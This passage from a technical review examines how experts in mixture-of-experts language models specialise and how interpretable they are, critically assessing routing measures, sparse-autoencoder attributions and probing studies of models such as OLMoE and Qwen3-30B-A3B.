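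Training on a measure also makes it less useful as a test, because the model can improve its score without its experts computing more varied functions. Suppose two identical experts both have the hidden vector $(1, 0)$. Swapping the two hidden neurons in one of them, along with their weights, changes its hidden vector to $(0, 1)$ but leaves its output the same. The intra-layer loss falls to zero, although the two experts still compute the same function. Training cannot swap neurons in one step, but experts that start from different random weights could learn the same features in different positions.

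The orthogonality loss has a different loophole, because it depends on the length of the output vectors. Halving every output cuts the penalty to about a quarter without changing the angles between them. The prediction loss may discourage this, but a fall in the penalty is still poor evidence that those angles have widened.

PES would have the same problem if researchers trained on it directly, which SimBal does not do. A model trained to have dissimilar outputs needs a separate test, such as the masking test.

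### An experiment to isolate diversity

The clearest test would hold routing constant. Researchers could assign experts by a fixed rule based on token identity, with equal gate values, so that each expert receives the same tokens in every run. They could then train matched models with penalties of different strengths on similar outputs, and train others with a reward for similarity. Measuring similarity by cosine would prevent models from reducing the penalty just by shrinking their outputs. If diversity helps, prediction loss should fall as the penalty grows, at least up to a point, and rise when training rewards similarity.

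A placebo loss would control for the general effects of adding a loss. For example, it could push every expert's output away from the same random direction, with its strength set to produce gradients of the same size as those of the loss being tested. This would disturb training about as much but do little to separate the experts. Each setting would need several random seeds, because the effect of the intra-layer loss was only a few times the variation between runs.

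Repeating the comparison with a learned router would show how much of the benefit depends on routing. If the penalty beats the placebo only when the router can adapt, diversity helps mainly by making experts easier for the router to tell apart. If the penalty also beats the placebo with fixed routing, different outputs are useful in themselves. Running the masking test on all of these models would show whether the added diversity also makes experts harder to replace.

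## Do experts specialise in anything a person can name?

Neither the masking test nor PES indicates what an expert does. Researchers investigate this by looking at which tokens the router sends to an expert, or by breaking the layer's output into recognisable features and tracing each feature to the experts that supply it. Published conclusions range from the claim that some experts specialise in Java or geometry to the claim that specialisation is a myth.

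### Where domains and words go

*OLMoE* introduced two simple routing measures in 2024:

$$\text{domain specialisation} = \frac{N_{E,D}}{N_D}, \qquad \text{vocabulary specialisation} = \frac{N_{E,x}}{N_x}$$

Here $N_D$ is the number of tokens in domain $D$, and $N_{E,D}$ is how many of them the router sends to expert $E$. The second measure is calculated the same way, but over all occurrences of a single vocabulary item $x$.

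OLMoE activates 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so by chance an expert would receive 12.5 per cent of the tokens in each domain. In the first layer, one expert received nearly all the tokens from scientific papers. The router used the experts much more evenly on general web text. In Mixtral, each expert's share stayed close to that model's own chance level in every domain.

Single words showed clearer patterns. In layer 7, one expert was the router's first choice for 98 per cent of occurrences of "Jesus" and 81 per cent of "pray". The router sent "Sunday", "Olympic" and "Christmas" to another expert, and most occurrences of "daughter" and "husband" to a third. In later layers, routing depended more on the word the model was about to predict than on the word it had just read.

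These measures show which expert a word goes to, but not what kinds of tokens that expert mostly processes. Suppose religious words make up one token in 2,000 and the same expert is always the first choice for them. If that expert is the first choice for one in 64 of all tokens, religious words make up only 3.2 per cent of the tokens for which it is the first choice.

Other studies sorted tokens by grammar or language. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (Antoine, Béchet and Langlais, 2024) found experts that favour certain parts of speech in six models. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that routing differs between languages in early and late layers but is much more similar across languages in the middle layers. The best description of an expert may therefore depend on which layer it is in.

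### Routing purity and the best possible router

The routing purity measure from Falke and colleagues starts from the expert's tokens instead of the domain's:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max_d f_i^d}{f_i}$$

where $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$ and $f_i^d$ is the share that go to expert $i$ and come from domain $d$. An expert that receives 60 per cent Thai and 40 per cent Hindi contributes 0.6 to the average. One that receives an even mix of all eight languages contributes 0.125.

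Falke and colleagues also built a reference router that reserves four of the 32 experts for each language. Forcing every token to follow this scheme gave a worse loss than using a learned router. They got the best results by forcing only about half of the tokens, the ones a separate classifier could most confidently assign to a language. The router could send the rest, which included digits, punctuation and names, to any expert. This mixed scheme beat every learned router they tested. Dividing tokens by language evidently helps, but only for about half of them, even in data chosen to make the languages easy to tell apart.

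Among 98 learned configurations, those that combined high purity with even use of the experts tended to have the lowest loss. Capping the number of tokens each expert could accept removed this benefit, because the layer left the excess tokens unprocessed.

The main result, that balancing should cover many sequences at once, also held in a model with 9.6 billion parameters. Balancing over 64 sequences instead of 4 lowered the loss, especially on scientific and mathematical text. This is less direct evidence of specialisation, because Falke and colleagues could not measure purity on ordinary training data.

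### Separate experts for separate subjects

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DBES*, compared routing in five large models on nine datasets, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine, law and programming. The most useful of their five measures for this question is domain isolation:

$$S_{\text{iso}}(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{D-1} \sum_{B \neq A} \cos\big(P^{(A)}, P^{(B)}\big)$$

$P^{(A)}$ lists how the tokens of domain $A$ divide among the experts in every layer, and $D$ is the number of domains. The score is 0 if all domains use the experts in the same proportions and 1 if domain $A$ shares no experts with the others.

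A second measure, routing specialisation, is how far each domain's use of experts departs from an even spread. The table gives the average of the published scores over the nine datasets.

| Model | Domain isolation | Routing specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

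The Qwen models use different experts for different subjects more than GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek-R1 do. Isolation is better evidence of this than routing specialisation, which would also be high if the same few experts dominated in every subject.

The difference between Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 is the opposite of what one would expect from Dai and colleagues' argument for shared experts, since only DeepSeek-R1 has one. The models also differ in training data, number of experts and load balancing, so the comparison does not refute the argument.

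Another DBES measure is how often at least one expert in a layer stays active for ten tokens in a row. The average was below 1 per cent in all five models. An expert that favours medicine therefore processes scattered tokens in a medical passage rather than the whole passage.

Other parts of the paper are weaker. Its "routing stiffness" score multiplies the router's outputs by random signs and averages them. Given enough samples, this average would be zero for any fixed router. As expected, the published score halves each time the number of samples doubles. The paper also reports that accuracy on medical and legal tasks rose from 66 to 94.48 per cent after fine-tuning that steered tokens towards specialised experts. That is a gain of 28.5 percentage points, although the paper calls it an absolute gain of 42.8 per cent. There is no comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, so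 it is unclear how much the choice of experts contributed.

### The argument from geometry

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* argues that specialisation is a by-product of how the model arranges its token vectors. The router calculates its raw scores, before any softmax, by multiplying a token's vector by a matrix $P$. For two tokens with vectors $u$ and $v$, the scores therefore satisfy

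$$\lVert Pu - Pv \rVert \le \lVert P \rVert \, \lVert u - v \rVert$$

where $\lVert P \rVert$ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. Tokens with nearly identical vectors must get nearly identical scores. The paper proves a tighter version of this limit, which concentrates on the directions in which real token vectors vary most.

The researchers checked the relationship in the middle layers of five models, using every pair of tokens within a sample of 16 web texts. Similar vectors always had similar scores, but dissimilar vectors sometimes did too, since the direction in which two tokens differ may not affect the router's scores. The paper's abstract calls similarity between token vectors "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but this evidence supports only "sufficient". Even that needs a qualification, because a tiny change in scores can alter which experts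 are selected when several are nearly tied.

The same pattern appeared in whole texts. Among 100 general web texts and 100 mathematical ones, those with similar average vectors used similar experts. Texts from different collections tended to have less similar vectors, which explains why earlier studies found experts that favour particular domains.

A second proof concerns load balancing. Suppose each token's vector is $\mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is common to all tokens in the batch and $\xi_i$ is specific to token $i$. A router that responds to $\mu$ pushes every token towards the same experts, so a load-balancing loss trains it not to. When the batch is a single Thai article, $\mu$ probably includes the fact that the text is Thai. This would explain why balancing over single sequences reduced purity in Falke and colleagues' experiments. The proof uses a simplified loss, but the router in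 gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with a load-balancing loss, does suppress the direction of $\mu$ in deep layers. Trinity-Mini, which balances its load without that loss, showed no such suppression.

Experts could still be interpretable. If token vectors encode subject and meaning, a router that follows them will also sort tokens by subject and meaning. The paper's case against human interpretation therefore depends on three further experiments.

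The first experiment used solutions by 60 language models to 30 problems from a mathematics competition. The researchers ran these texts through three mixture-of-experts models and found the experts that accounted for 80 per cent of the processing of each text. Solutions to the same problem by different language models shared about 60 per cent of these experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same language model. Writing style evidently affects routing about as much as the choice of problem does. But all 30 problems are competition mathematics, so the experiment can't show whether mathematical and legal texts use different experts.

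In the second experiment, Ling-mini, a model trained to follow instructions, used nearly the same experts to read both prompts in a related pair. Once it began to answer, its expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and nothing in the prompts indicated which would happen.

In the third experiment, a difficult exam question and a passage about Wimbledon used almost the same experts in the last layers of gpt-oss-20b while the model was reading them. Their routing diverged when the model began to write. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the loss by less than 10 per cent on prompts but by much more on answers. The paper suggests that the last layers are preparing the model's opening words, which follow a fixed format in gpt-oss. Removing the special formatting around the prompt weakened the effect.

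These experiments are a good reason not to label an expert from prompts alone. They are weaker evidence that experts have no speciality a person can name, because an expert that specialised in the opening format of an answer would still have a clear function.

### A committee for every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a small "standing committee" of experts dominates whatever the subject. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains and calculated each expert's average routing weight in each domain. The candidates for a layer's committee were the experts among the top $K$ in more than 80 per cent of the domains. From these, they kept those with the best combinations of high average rank and stable rank.

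Committees in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B had one to five members and held at most 70.5 per cent of the routing weight. The paper's tables show a committee with more than half of the weight in only 15 of 90 layers: 10 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 5 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and none in OLMoE. The abstract, however, says that the committee "consistently captures the majority of routing mass".

The choice of token matters even more, because by default the method reads the routing only at the last token of each question. If every multiple-choice prompt ends with the same formatting, the router handles nearly the same token in nearly the same role each time, so one would expect the same experts to appear for biology and law even if the two subjects use different experts earlier in the question. A committee that dominated on every token would also be hard to reconcile with the fairly even use of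 experts that *OLMoE* reports on general web text.

Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages, and again found small committees. They list the members for 14 layers. Of the 28 members on web text, 8 were also on the same layer's committee for MMLU, and in 6 of the 14 layers the two committees shared no members. Random selection would produce only about one match, so some experts have a broad role, but most of the committee changes with the type of text.

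They also disabled the committee in one layer at a time and tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MMLU:

| Layer disabled | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% | 40% |
| 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% | 19% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% | 14% |
| 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% | 5% |

The committee clearly matters for this task, but what it does is less clear. A model that had lost only its knowledge or reasoning could still guess among MMLU's four options, and should be right on about 25 per cent of the questions it answered. The lower scores suggest that disabling the committee disrupted the way the model produces an answer. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not disable random experts for comparison.

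In their examples, words such as "which", "suppose", "the" and "in" repeatedly went to the same committee members across domains, while technical terms went to many different experts. If this holds up, the committee specialises in grammar and the framing of questions. That would be evidence against experts specialising in school subjects, but experts could still have specialisms that a person can name.

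### The same word with a different meaning

Routing by vocabulary could explain why many experts appear to specialise in a subject, since medical texts contain medical words. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, controlled for this with 1,000 pairs of sentences that shared a word, such as "carry" in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". The word had the same meaning in only some of the pairs. They asked each model to define the word in its context and compared the experts it used for the two sentences.

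Because models with fewer experts overlap more by chance, they corrected the overlap:

$$\text{score} = \frac{o/K - K/N}{1 - K/N}$$

where $o$ is the number of experts that the two selections have in common. If DeepSeek-R1, with 8 of 256 experts active, used 6 of the same experts both times, the score would be $(0.75 - 0.031)/(1 - 0.031) = 0.74$. Chance overlap gives 0 and complete overlap gives 1.

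In all six models tested, overlap was higher when the meaning was the same. A second test replaced the word and kept the rest of the sentence, for example changing "glorious" to "splendid" or "notable". Overlap with the original was again higher in all six models when the replacement had the same meaning.

The effects are statistically clear but small, averaging only a few hundredths across layers. They are larger in the middle layers, where Bandarkar and colleagues found the most similar routing across languages. These results suggest that the middle layers route partly by meaning. The first test may overstate the effect, because sentences that use a word in the same sense are more likely to be about the same topic.

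This is consistent with the argument from geometry. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* itself compared "apple" in everyday text and in computer code, and found that gpt-oss-20b used similar experts for both in its first layer but increasingly different ones in later layers. The surrounding text had changed the word's vector, so the router selected different experts.

### Features instead of subjects

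All these studies use categories chosen in advance, whether subjects, words or meanings. A sparse autoencoder can derive categories from the model itself. It is a network trained to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a long list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of which must be zero for any one token. Because so few latents can be active at once, each tends to respond to a recognisable feature, such as import statements in Java. Researchers name a latent by examining the texts that activate it.

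Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained a sparse autoencoder with about a million latents on the output of each of three layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each layer has 128 experts, of which 8 are active per token. An active latent's value $a$ is a weighted sum of the entries in the layer's output $y$, plus a constant. Since $y$ is the sum of the experts' weighted outputs, the value splits exactly into one part per expert:

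$$a = w \cdot y + b = \sum_i g_i \,(w \cdot f_i) + b$$

where $w$ and $b$ belong to the latent, $g_i$ is expert $i$'s gate value and $f_i$ is its output.

Suppose three experts have gate values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the products $w \cdot f_i$ are 4, 1 and −1. Their contributions are 2, 0.3 and −0.2. Zhuo and colleagues drop negative contributions, so the first expert gets 87 per cent of the credit and the second 13 per cent. They average each expert's share over 1.5 billion tokens, then rescale the averages to add up to 1 for each latent. An expert "dominates" a latent if its final share is at least 20 per cent; an equal division among all the experts would give each 0.8 per cent.

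| | Layer 4 | Layer 30 | Layer 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents with exactly one dominant expert | 57.4% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
| Latents with one or two | 89.9% | 85.1% | 92.7% |
| Latents with none | 7.0% | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Pairs of experts with no latents in common | 37.8% | 40.5% | 37.5% |
| Mean overlap between two experts' sets | 0.0017 | 0.0016 | 0.0021 |
| Median overlap | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

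The overlap between two experts is the number of latents that both dominate, divided by the number that either dominates. On average, 46 to 59 per cent of the latents in an expert's set were in no other expert's set. Gate values do not explain the concentration, since the largest gate value in layer 30 averaged 0.23, while the largest contribution to an active latent averaged 0.51.

The sets are nearly disjoint, but the low mean overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. Most latents have only one or two dominant experts out of 128, so the sets would overlap little even by chance. If dominant experts were assigned at random in layer 30, with the number per latent unchanged and all experts having sets of equal size, the mean overlap would be about 0.0019, slightly above the measured 0.0016.

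The overlap is spread unevenly across pairs of experts. Under random assignment, a typical pair would share about 35 latents, but 40.5 per cent of real pairs shared none. In layer 30, a tenth of the pairs accounted for 78.5 per cent of the shared latents. Zhuo and colleagues found that the experts in overlapping pairs are usually related, such as two that both deal with punctuation.

### What the experts in one layer are called

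Zhuo and colleagues named the experts in layer 30 by having GPT-5.5 describe up to 2,000 latents from each expert's set, turn the descriptions into a short label for the expert, and sort the labels into eleven groups. Computing has 28 experts, text form (punctuation, delimiters and document structure) has 21, and mathematics and reasoning has 20. Sorting text by subject would have missed the text-form group.

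For four experts, GPT-5.5 also judged how many of the latents matched the expert's theme. The last column gives the result for a random sample of latents from the other 127 experts.

| Expert | Theme | Share of its own latents | Share of other experts' latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
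| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

These are strong themes, and far narrower than "code" or "mathematics". But other experts may deal with Java too. If each expert supplied the full 2,000 latents, 1.9 per cent of the other 127 experts' latents would be about 4,800, compared with about 1,700 for expert 50, the Java expert. Expert 50 would then hold only about a quarter of the Java latents in the sample, though some of the 4,800 may be misjudged.

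Not every expert has a single theme. Expert 72 was labelled "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness". The tokens it receives are mostly words like "the" and "of", so a list of them shows almost no sign of the algorithms. One of its latents responds only to the "less than or equal to" sign in a binary search, and the sign alone would not reveal the connection to algorithms. Features can therefore reveal functions that token counts miss, including combinations nobody would have thought to look for.

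Like PES, the method can miss experts that write the same information in different directions, because the autoencoder may give each direction its own latent. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders can split one feature across several latents. The labels reduce this problem somewhat, since two experts with duplicate features should get similar labels. The results also come from a single model, with labels for only one of the three layers. Still, they agree with the finding in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts perform narrow tasks.

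### Specialisation over the course of training

*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2026) also uses sparse autoencoders, but to produce a single number, the Semantic Specialization Index, which measures how far a model's experts specialise by meaning. The researchers compared the index with language-modelling performance and found that specialisation does not move steadily in one direction during training or keep increasing as models get better. They suggest that there is a best level of specialisation.

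Such a level is plausible, and Lv and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they forced experts to respond more selectively. But training changes many things besides specialisation, so showing that too much specialisation does harm would require varying it while keeping the amount of training fixed. The result does show that a higher index doesn't necessarily mean a better model.

### One model, two descriptions

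Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies compare different things. The same router can send law and biology questions to the same experts at the final token, separate the two senses of "carry" in the middle of a sentence, and use one expert mostly for Java. Studies of subjects, word meanings and latents would then reach different conclusions, each correct at its own level of detail.

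The committee and the Java expert are harder to reconcile because both studies examined Qwen3-30B-A3B. Wang, Xu and colleagues list experts 116, 65 and 40 as the committee in layer 30, and experts 57, 24 and 92 as the committee in layer 31. Zhuo and colleagues describe two experts in their layer 30 as specialists, expert 40 in competitive programming and expert 57 in front-end web development. If the two papers number the layers in the same way, expert 40 supposedly serves every subject but is also described as a programming specialist. If the numbering differs by one, so that Zhuo and colleagues' layer 30 is the other paper's layer 31, the same is true of expert 57.

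Both descriptions could be correct, because one weighs experts by routing and the other counts latents. Suppose an expert dominates 2,000 latents, of which 1,600 concern web pages and each respond to one token in a million. Together, those 1,600 latents would respond to at most 0.16 per cent of tokens. One more latent that responds at the end of every question could matter far more on MMLU but would hardly affect the expert's label. The names in *SAE Interprets MoE* therefore describe the range of features an expert handles, not the tokens it processes most often.

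Ablation could test whether an expert's name also describes what the model needs it for. Zhuo and colleagues predict that removing an expert would mainly affect the latents it dominates. If so, removing expert 50 should raise the loss mainly on Java, and raise it more there than removing another expert with equally large gate values and outputs.

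## Are mixture-of-experts models easier to interpret than dense ones?

Interpreting a mixture-of-experts model involves explaining the neurons inside each expert as well as naming the expert. A neuron here is one entry of the hidden vector between the expert's first matrix and its last. Several studies report that sparse routing makes these neurons easier to interpret than those in dense models. Mixture-of-experts models probably do have some advantage, but the main comparison is set up in ways that favour them, which could account for much of the gap. An expert may also lack a single purpose even if its neurons are easy to interpret.

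### More concepts than neurons

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to a single concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Researchers usually attribute polysemantic neurons to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The network gives each feature its own direction, but the directions cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere with one another. The interference does little harm when features are rare, because two overlapping features seldom occur in the same token.

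Suppose a hidden layer with two neurons represents three features along the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, the hidden vector is $(1, 0)$. Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the correct feature strengths. If the second and third features are both present, the hidden vector is $(-1, 0)$, and both features appear at half their true strength.

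These neurons would be hard to interpret one at a time. The first has the value −0.5 when either the second or the third feature is present, so researchers cannot tell from that value which one is present. Deleting that neuron would disturb all three features. A sparse autoencoder can often separate the features, but researchers have to train one for every layer they want to study.

Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. In a layer with two neurons, features along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are at right angles, so they do not interfere, but each neuron responds to both.

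### Less superposition in toy models

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) studied superposition in small networks that compress a list of numbers and then rebuild it. Each number stands for one feature. It is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. Because the researchers define the features, they can see exactly how a network represents each one.

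An expert with $m$ hidden dimensions compresses the input $x$ and rebuilds it as follows:

$$h = W x, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The router picks $K$ experts for each input and adds their weighted reconstructions. Each feature has its own column in $W$, with a length of about 1 if the expert represents the feature and 0 if the expert ignores it. Adding up the squared lengths therefore gives roughly the number of features that the expert represents. Dividing by $m$ gives features per dimension, which is 1.5 in the example of three features and two neurons. A value above 1 indicates superposition.

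The main comparison used 100 features and four models, each with 20 hidden dimensions in total.

| Model | Dimensions per expert | Active experts | Active dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | – | 20 |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The number of features per dimension was highest in the dense model and fell as the number of experts rose. Chaudhari and colleagues call the models with more experts "more monosemantic", by which they mean less superposition. Their result concerns interference between features, not whether each neuron has one meaning.

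The dense model also rebuilt its inputs more accurately, with a loss about 0.03 to 0.08 lower than that of the mixture-of-experts models, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Superposition let the dense model represent more than 20 features. The mixture-of-experts models tended to stop at about 20, which partly explains why they were easier to interpret.

The size of the trend is uncertain because of how the researchers averaged over experts. Their formula is

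$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{e} p_e \, \frac{\lVert W^e \rVert_F^2}{m}$$

and the paper describes $p_e$ both as the probability that the router uses expert $e$ and as the expert's average gate value. Probabilities of use add up to $K$, so dividing by $K$ gives a proper average. Average gate values add up to 1, so dividing by $K$ would halve the score of the model with 10 experts and cut the score of the model with 20 experts to a fifth, whatever the experts represented. If the researchers used gate values, this division produced part of the fall.

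Removing superposition completely could take an enormous number of experts. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a model with a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together. This model would need about 17 trillion experts for 100 features, of which 10 are active at a time.

### One-neuron probes in real models

*The Expert Strikes Back* reports the main test in real language models, which compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones, matched where possible by active parameters. The test covered 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of the typesetting language LaTeX, 20 elements of computer code and 10 properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit.

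For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of it. In each expert or dense feed-forward network, they ranked neurons by

$$a_j = \left| \bar{h}_j^{+} - \bar{h}_j^{-} \right|,$$

the gap between the neuron's average value on examples of the concept and its average value on other tokens. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to recognise the concept from only the top $k$ neurons, with $k$ ranging from 1 to 64. If a probe works well with $k = 1$, a single neuron is enough to recognise the concept.

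They measured success by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the tokens picked out by the probe that really are examples, and recall is the share of examples that the probe finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Experts outperformed dense networks on nearly every concept. The gap was widest at $k = 1$, where experts often came close to their best score with a single neuron, while dense networks needed more. Scores were lower in Mixtral, which activates a quarter of its experts, than in sparser models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates a sixteenth. The researchers conclude that neurons become more monosemantic as routing gets sparser.

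The researchers searched every layer of both kinds of model, so the result does not depend on one unrepresentative layer. They scored each probe on the quarter of the tokens held out from its training. To check whether the advantage came simply from having more parameters, they compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model of about the same total size. OLMoE scored higher, although OLMo-7B uses about seven times as many parameters per token.

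### How the search favours experts

For each concept, the researchers reported the best layer in a dense model but the best single expert in a mixture-of-experts model. OLMo-7B has 32 layers, while OLMoE has 1,024 experts. The highest of 1,024 scores is more likely to be partly due to luck than the highest of 32, especially when each score is based on few tokens.

Each expert's probes used only the tokens that the router sent to that expert. If Qwen3-30B-A3B spreads the 5,000 tokens evenly, each expert receives about 312, and only 78 of those are in the test set. The paper mentions no separate set of tokens for choosing the best expert, so the researchers may have chosen it by the same test score they reported.

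If every one-neuron probe in every model had a true accuracy of 80 per cent, no model would be easier to interpret than another. The table shows the best score expected by chance in that case, which indicates how large the effect could be.

| Model | Candidates | Test tokens for each | Expected best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | 36 | 1,250 | 82% |
| Mixtral | 256 | about 312 | 86% |
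| OLMoE | 1,024 | about 156 | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | about 78 | 95% |

Chance alone would put the experts ahead of the dense network and the sparser models ahead of Mixtral, which is the pattern the study reports. The effect of chance is probably smaller than calculated, because experts differ in true accuracy and the best ones may receive more than their share of the relevant tokens. But the calculation shows that neither the gap nor the trend with sparsity can be trusted without a fresh set of test tokens.

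Sending an expert only its own tokens can also raise F1 directly. Examples made up half of the original sample, but they may make up a different share of the tokens that reach one expert. If that share were 90 per cent, a probe that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.95 without using any neuron. On a balanced sample, its F1 would be 0.67.

The researchers filtered the tokens to measure how an expert represents what it receives. This is reasonable, since an expert's neurons do nothing on other tokens. But a high score then covers only the examples of a concept that reach the expert. Suppose an expert receives a tenth of all closing brackets and one of its neurons recognises them perfectly. The neuron's F1 is 1 within the expert but only 0.18 over the whole text, because it misses the other nine tenths of the brackets.

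Even a perfect probe would show only that a neuron separates the concept from the other tokens in the sample, not that the neuron is monosemantic. The neuron might also respond to something rare, such as the names of Norse gods. If those names made up one token in 10,000, the 2,500 other tokens would probably contain none. At $k = 1$, the 58 concepts involve at most 58 of OLMoE's roughly one million neurons, so the study describes the best neurons rather than typical ones.

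Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, repeated the comparison and avoided some of these problems. Their 20 concepts were preferences a user might state, such as wanting a formal style. They used about 50,000 tokens per class and measured balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on examples of the concept and its accuracy on other tokens. A probe that always answers "yes" scores only 50 per cent on this measure.

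The mixture-of-experts models still did better than dense ones with similar numbers of active parameters, including at $k = 1$. Under the same assumptions as in the table, chance would raise the best score in Qwen3-30B-A3B only from 80 to about 84 per cent, because there are so many tokens. This is the best reason to think part of the advantage is real. But Islam and colleagues also picked the best expert and used only the tokens routed to it.

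A fairer test would score the dense neurons on the same filtered tokens. It would also divide each dense layer's neurons into groups the size of an expert, so that both searches had a similar number of candidates. The training data also differs, even between OLMoE and OLMo-7B. Omi and colleagues trained dense and mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters, and such pairs would make a better comparison.

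### Labels for whole experts

*The Expert Strikes Back* also tried to describe each expert as a whole. It covered all the experts in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and another open model, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. For each expert, it identified the 40 short passages in which the expert's output, multiplied by its gate value, had the largest norm. A language model read 20 of these, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence label.

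A second language model then judged which of 20 new passages fitted the label. Ten came from the remaining strong examples and ten from other experts in the same layer. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sparsest of the three models, had the highest average.

These scores describe only an expert's strongest examples. The researchers searched two million tokens, and an average expert in OLMoE would have received about 250,000 of them. A label could fit the top 40 passages very well but almost none of the rest.

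Lasy and colleagues applied the same labelling method in a stricter test. For each expert, they used 15 passages in which the router selected it, whether or not its output was large, and 85 in which the router did not select it. The average F1 was 0.305 in OLMoE and 0.383 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.26 for calling every passage a match. In OLMoE, 19 per cent of the labels scored zero because they were too narrow.

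Lasy and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly. In the original test, calling every passage a match would score 0.67. A label that fits 80 per cent of matching passages and 20 per cent of others would score 0.80 in that test and 0.55 in the stricter one, only because the mix of matching and non-matching passages differs. The rest of the drop probably reflects the more ordinary passages and a stricter judge, which did not accept a shared word as a match.

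One failure in the original study shows how a label can miss much of what an expert does. An expert in OLMoE's layer 11 was labelled as completing common abbreviations, because 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.". But it also helped to complete "jungle", "Answers", file paths and web addresses. In the test, every passage the judge accepted was correct, but the judge found only 30 per cent of the passages it should have accepted.

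#### Triggers and targets

To test whether the labels describe what experts contribute to predictions, the researchers picked 10 random experts from each of three OLMoE layers and wrote 20 test sentences for each expert. Each sentence had a trigger word, where they expected the expert to run, and a target word that the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room".

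They ranked all 64 experts in the layer by direct logit attribution, an estimate of how much each expert's output adds to the model's raw score for the target. In most cases, the expert ranked first or at least in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80 per cent of the time.

A place in the top eight is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only eight experts run and the other 56 contribute zero, so any selected expert with a positive contribution is automatically in the top eight. The 80 per cent figure is also about what we would expect by chance, since a router that used all experts evenly would skip each expert 87.5 per cent of the time. The difference between the two sets of sentences is still good evidence that labels help predict when an expert will run.

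The researchers describe this as causal evidence, but they did not remove any experts. Direct logit attribution leaves out an expert's effects through later layers, and it does not show what the model would predict without that expert. In *From Observation to Intervention*, removing a token's top expert from OLMoE's layer 9, one of the three layers tested here, had little effect on the average loss. The effect may be larger on words that match an expert's label, and ablating these 30 experts could test that.

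#### Narrow tasks

The researchers concluded from the labels that most experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects such as biology. For example, some complete chemical suffixes, and others continue a phrase after "and". They also checked this without the labels, by applying their vocabulary-cluster measure of selectivity to the tokens an expert received and to those its output promoted. An expert scores 0 if it matches the layer's average and 1 if it has no overlap with it.

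The table gives the results for three experts that the paper presents as case studies, using 10 broad clusters and 5,000 fine ones.

| Expert's role | Label F1 | Tokens received (10 / 5,000 clusters) | Tokens promoted (10 / 5,000 clusters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing LaTeX brackets | 1.00 | 0.012 / 0.065 | 0.049 / 0.349 |
| Terms from role-playing games | 0.82 | 0.028 / 0.102 | 0.106 / 0.417 |
| Names from Asia and Africa | 0.88 | 0.112 / 0.176 | 0.033 / 0.130 |

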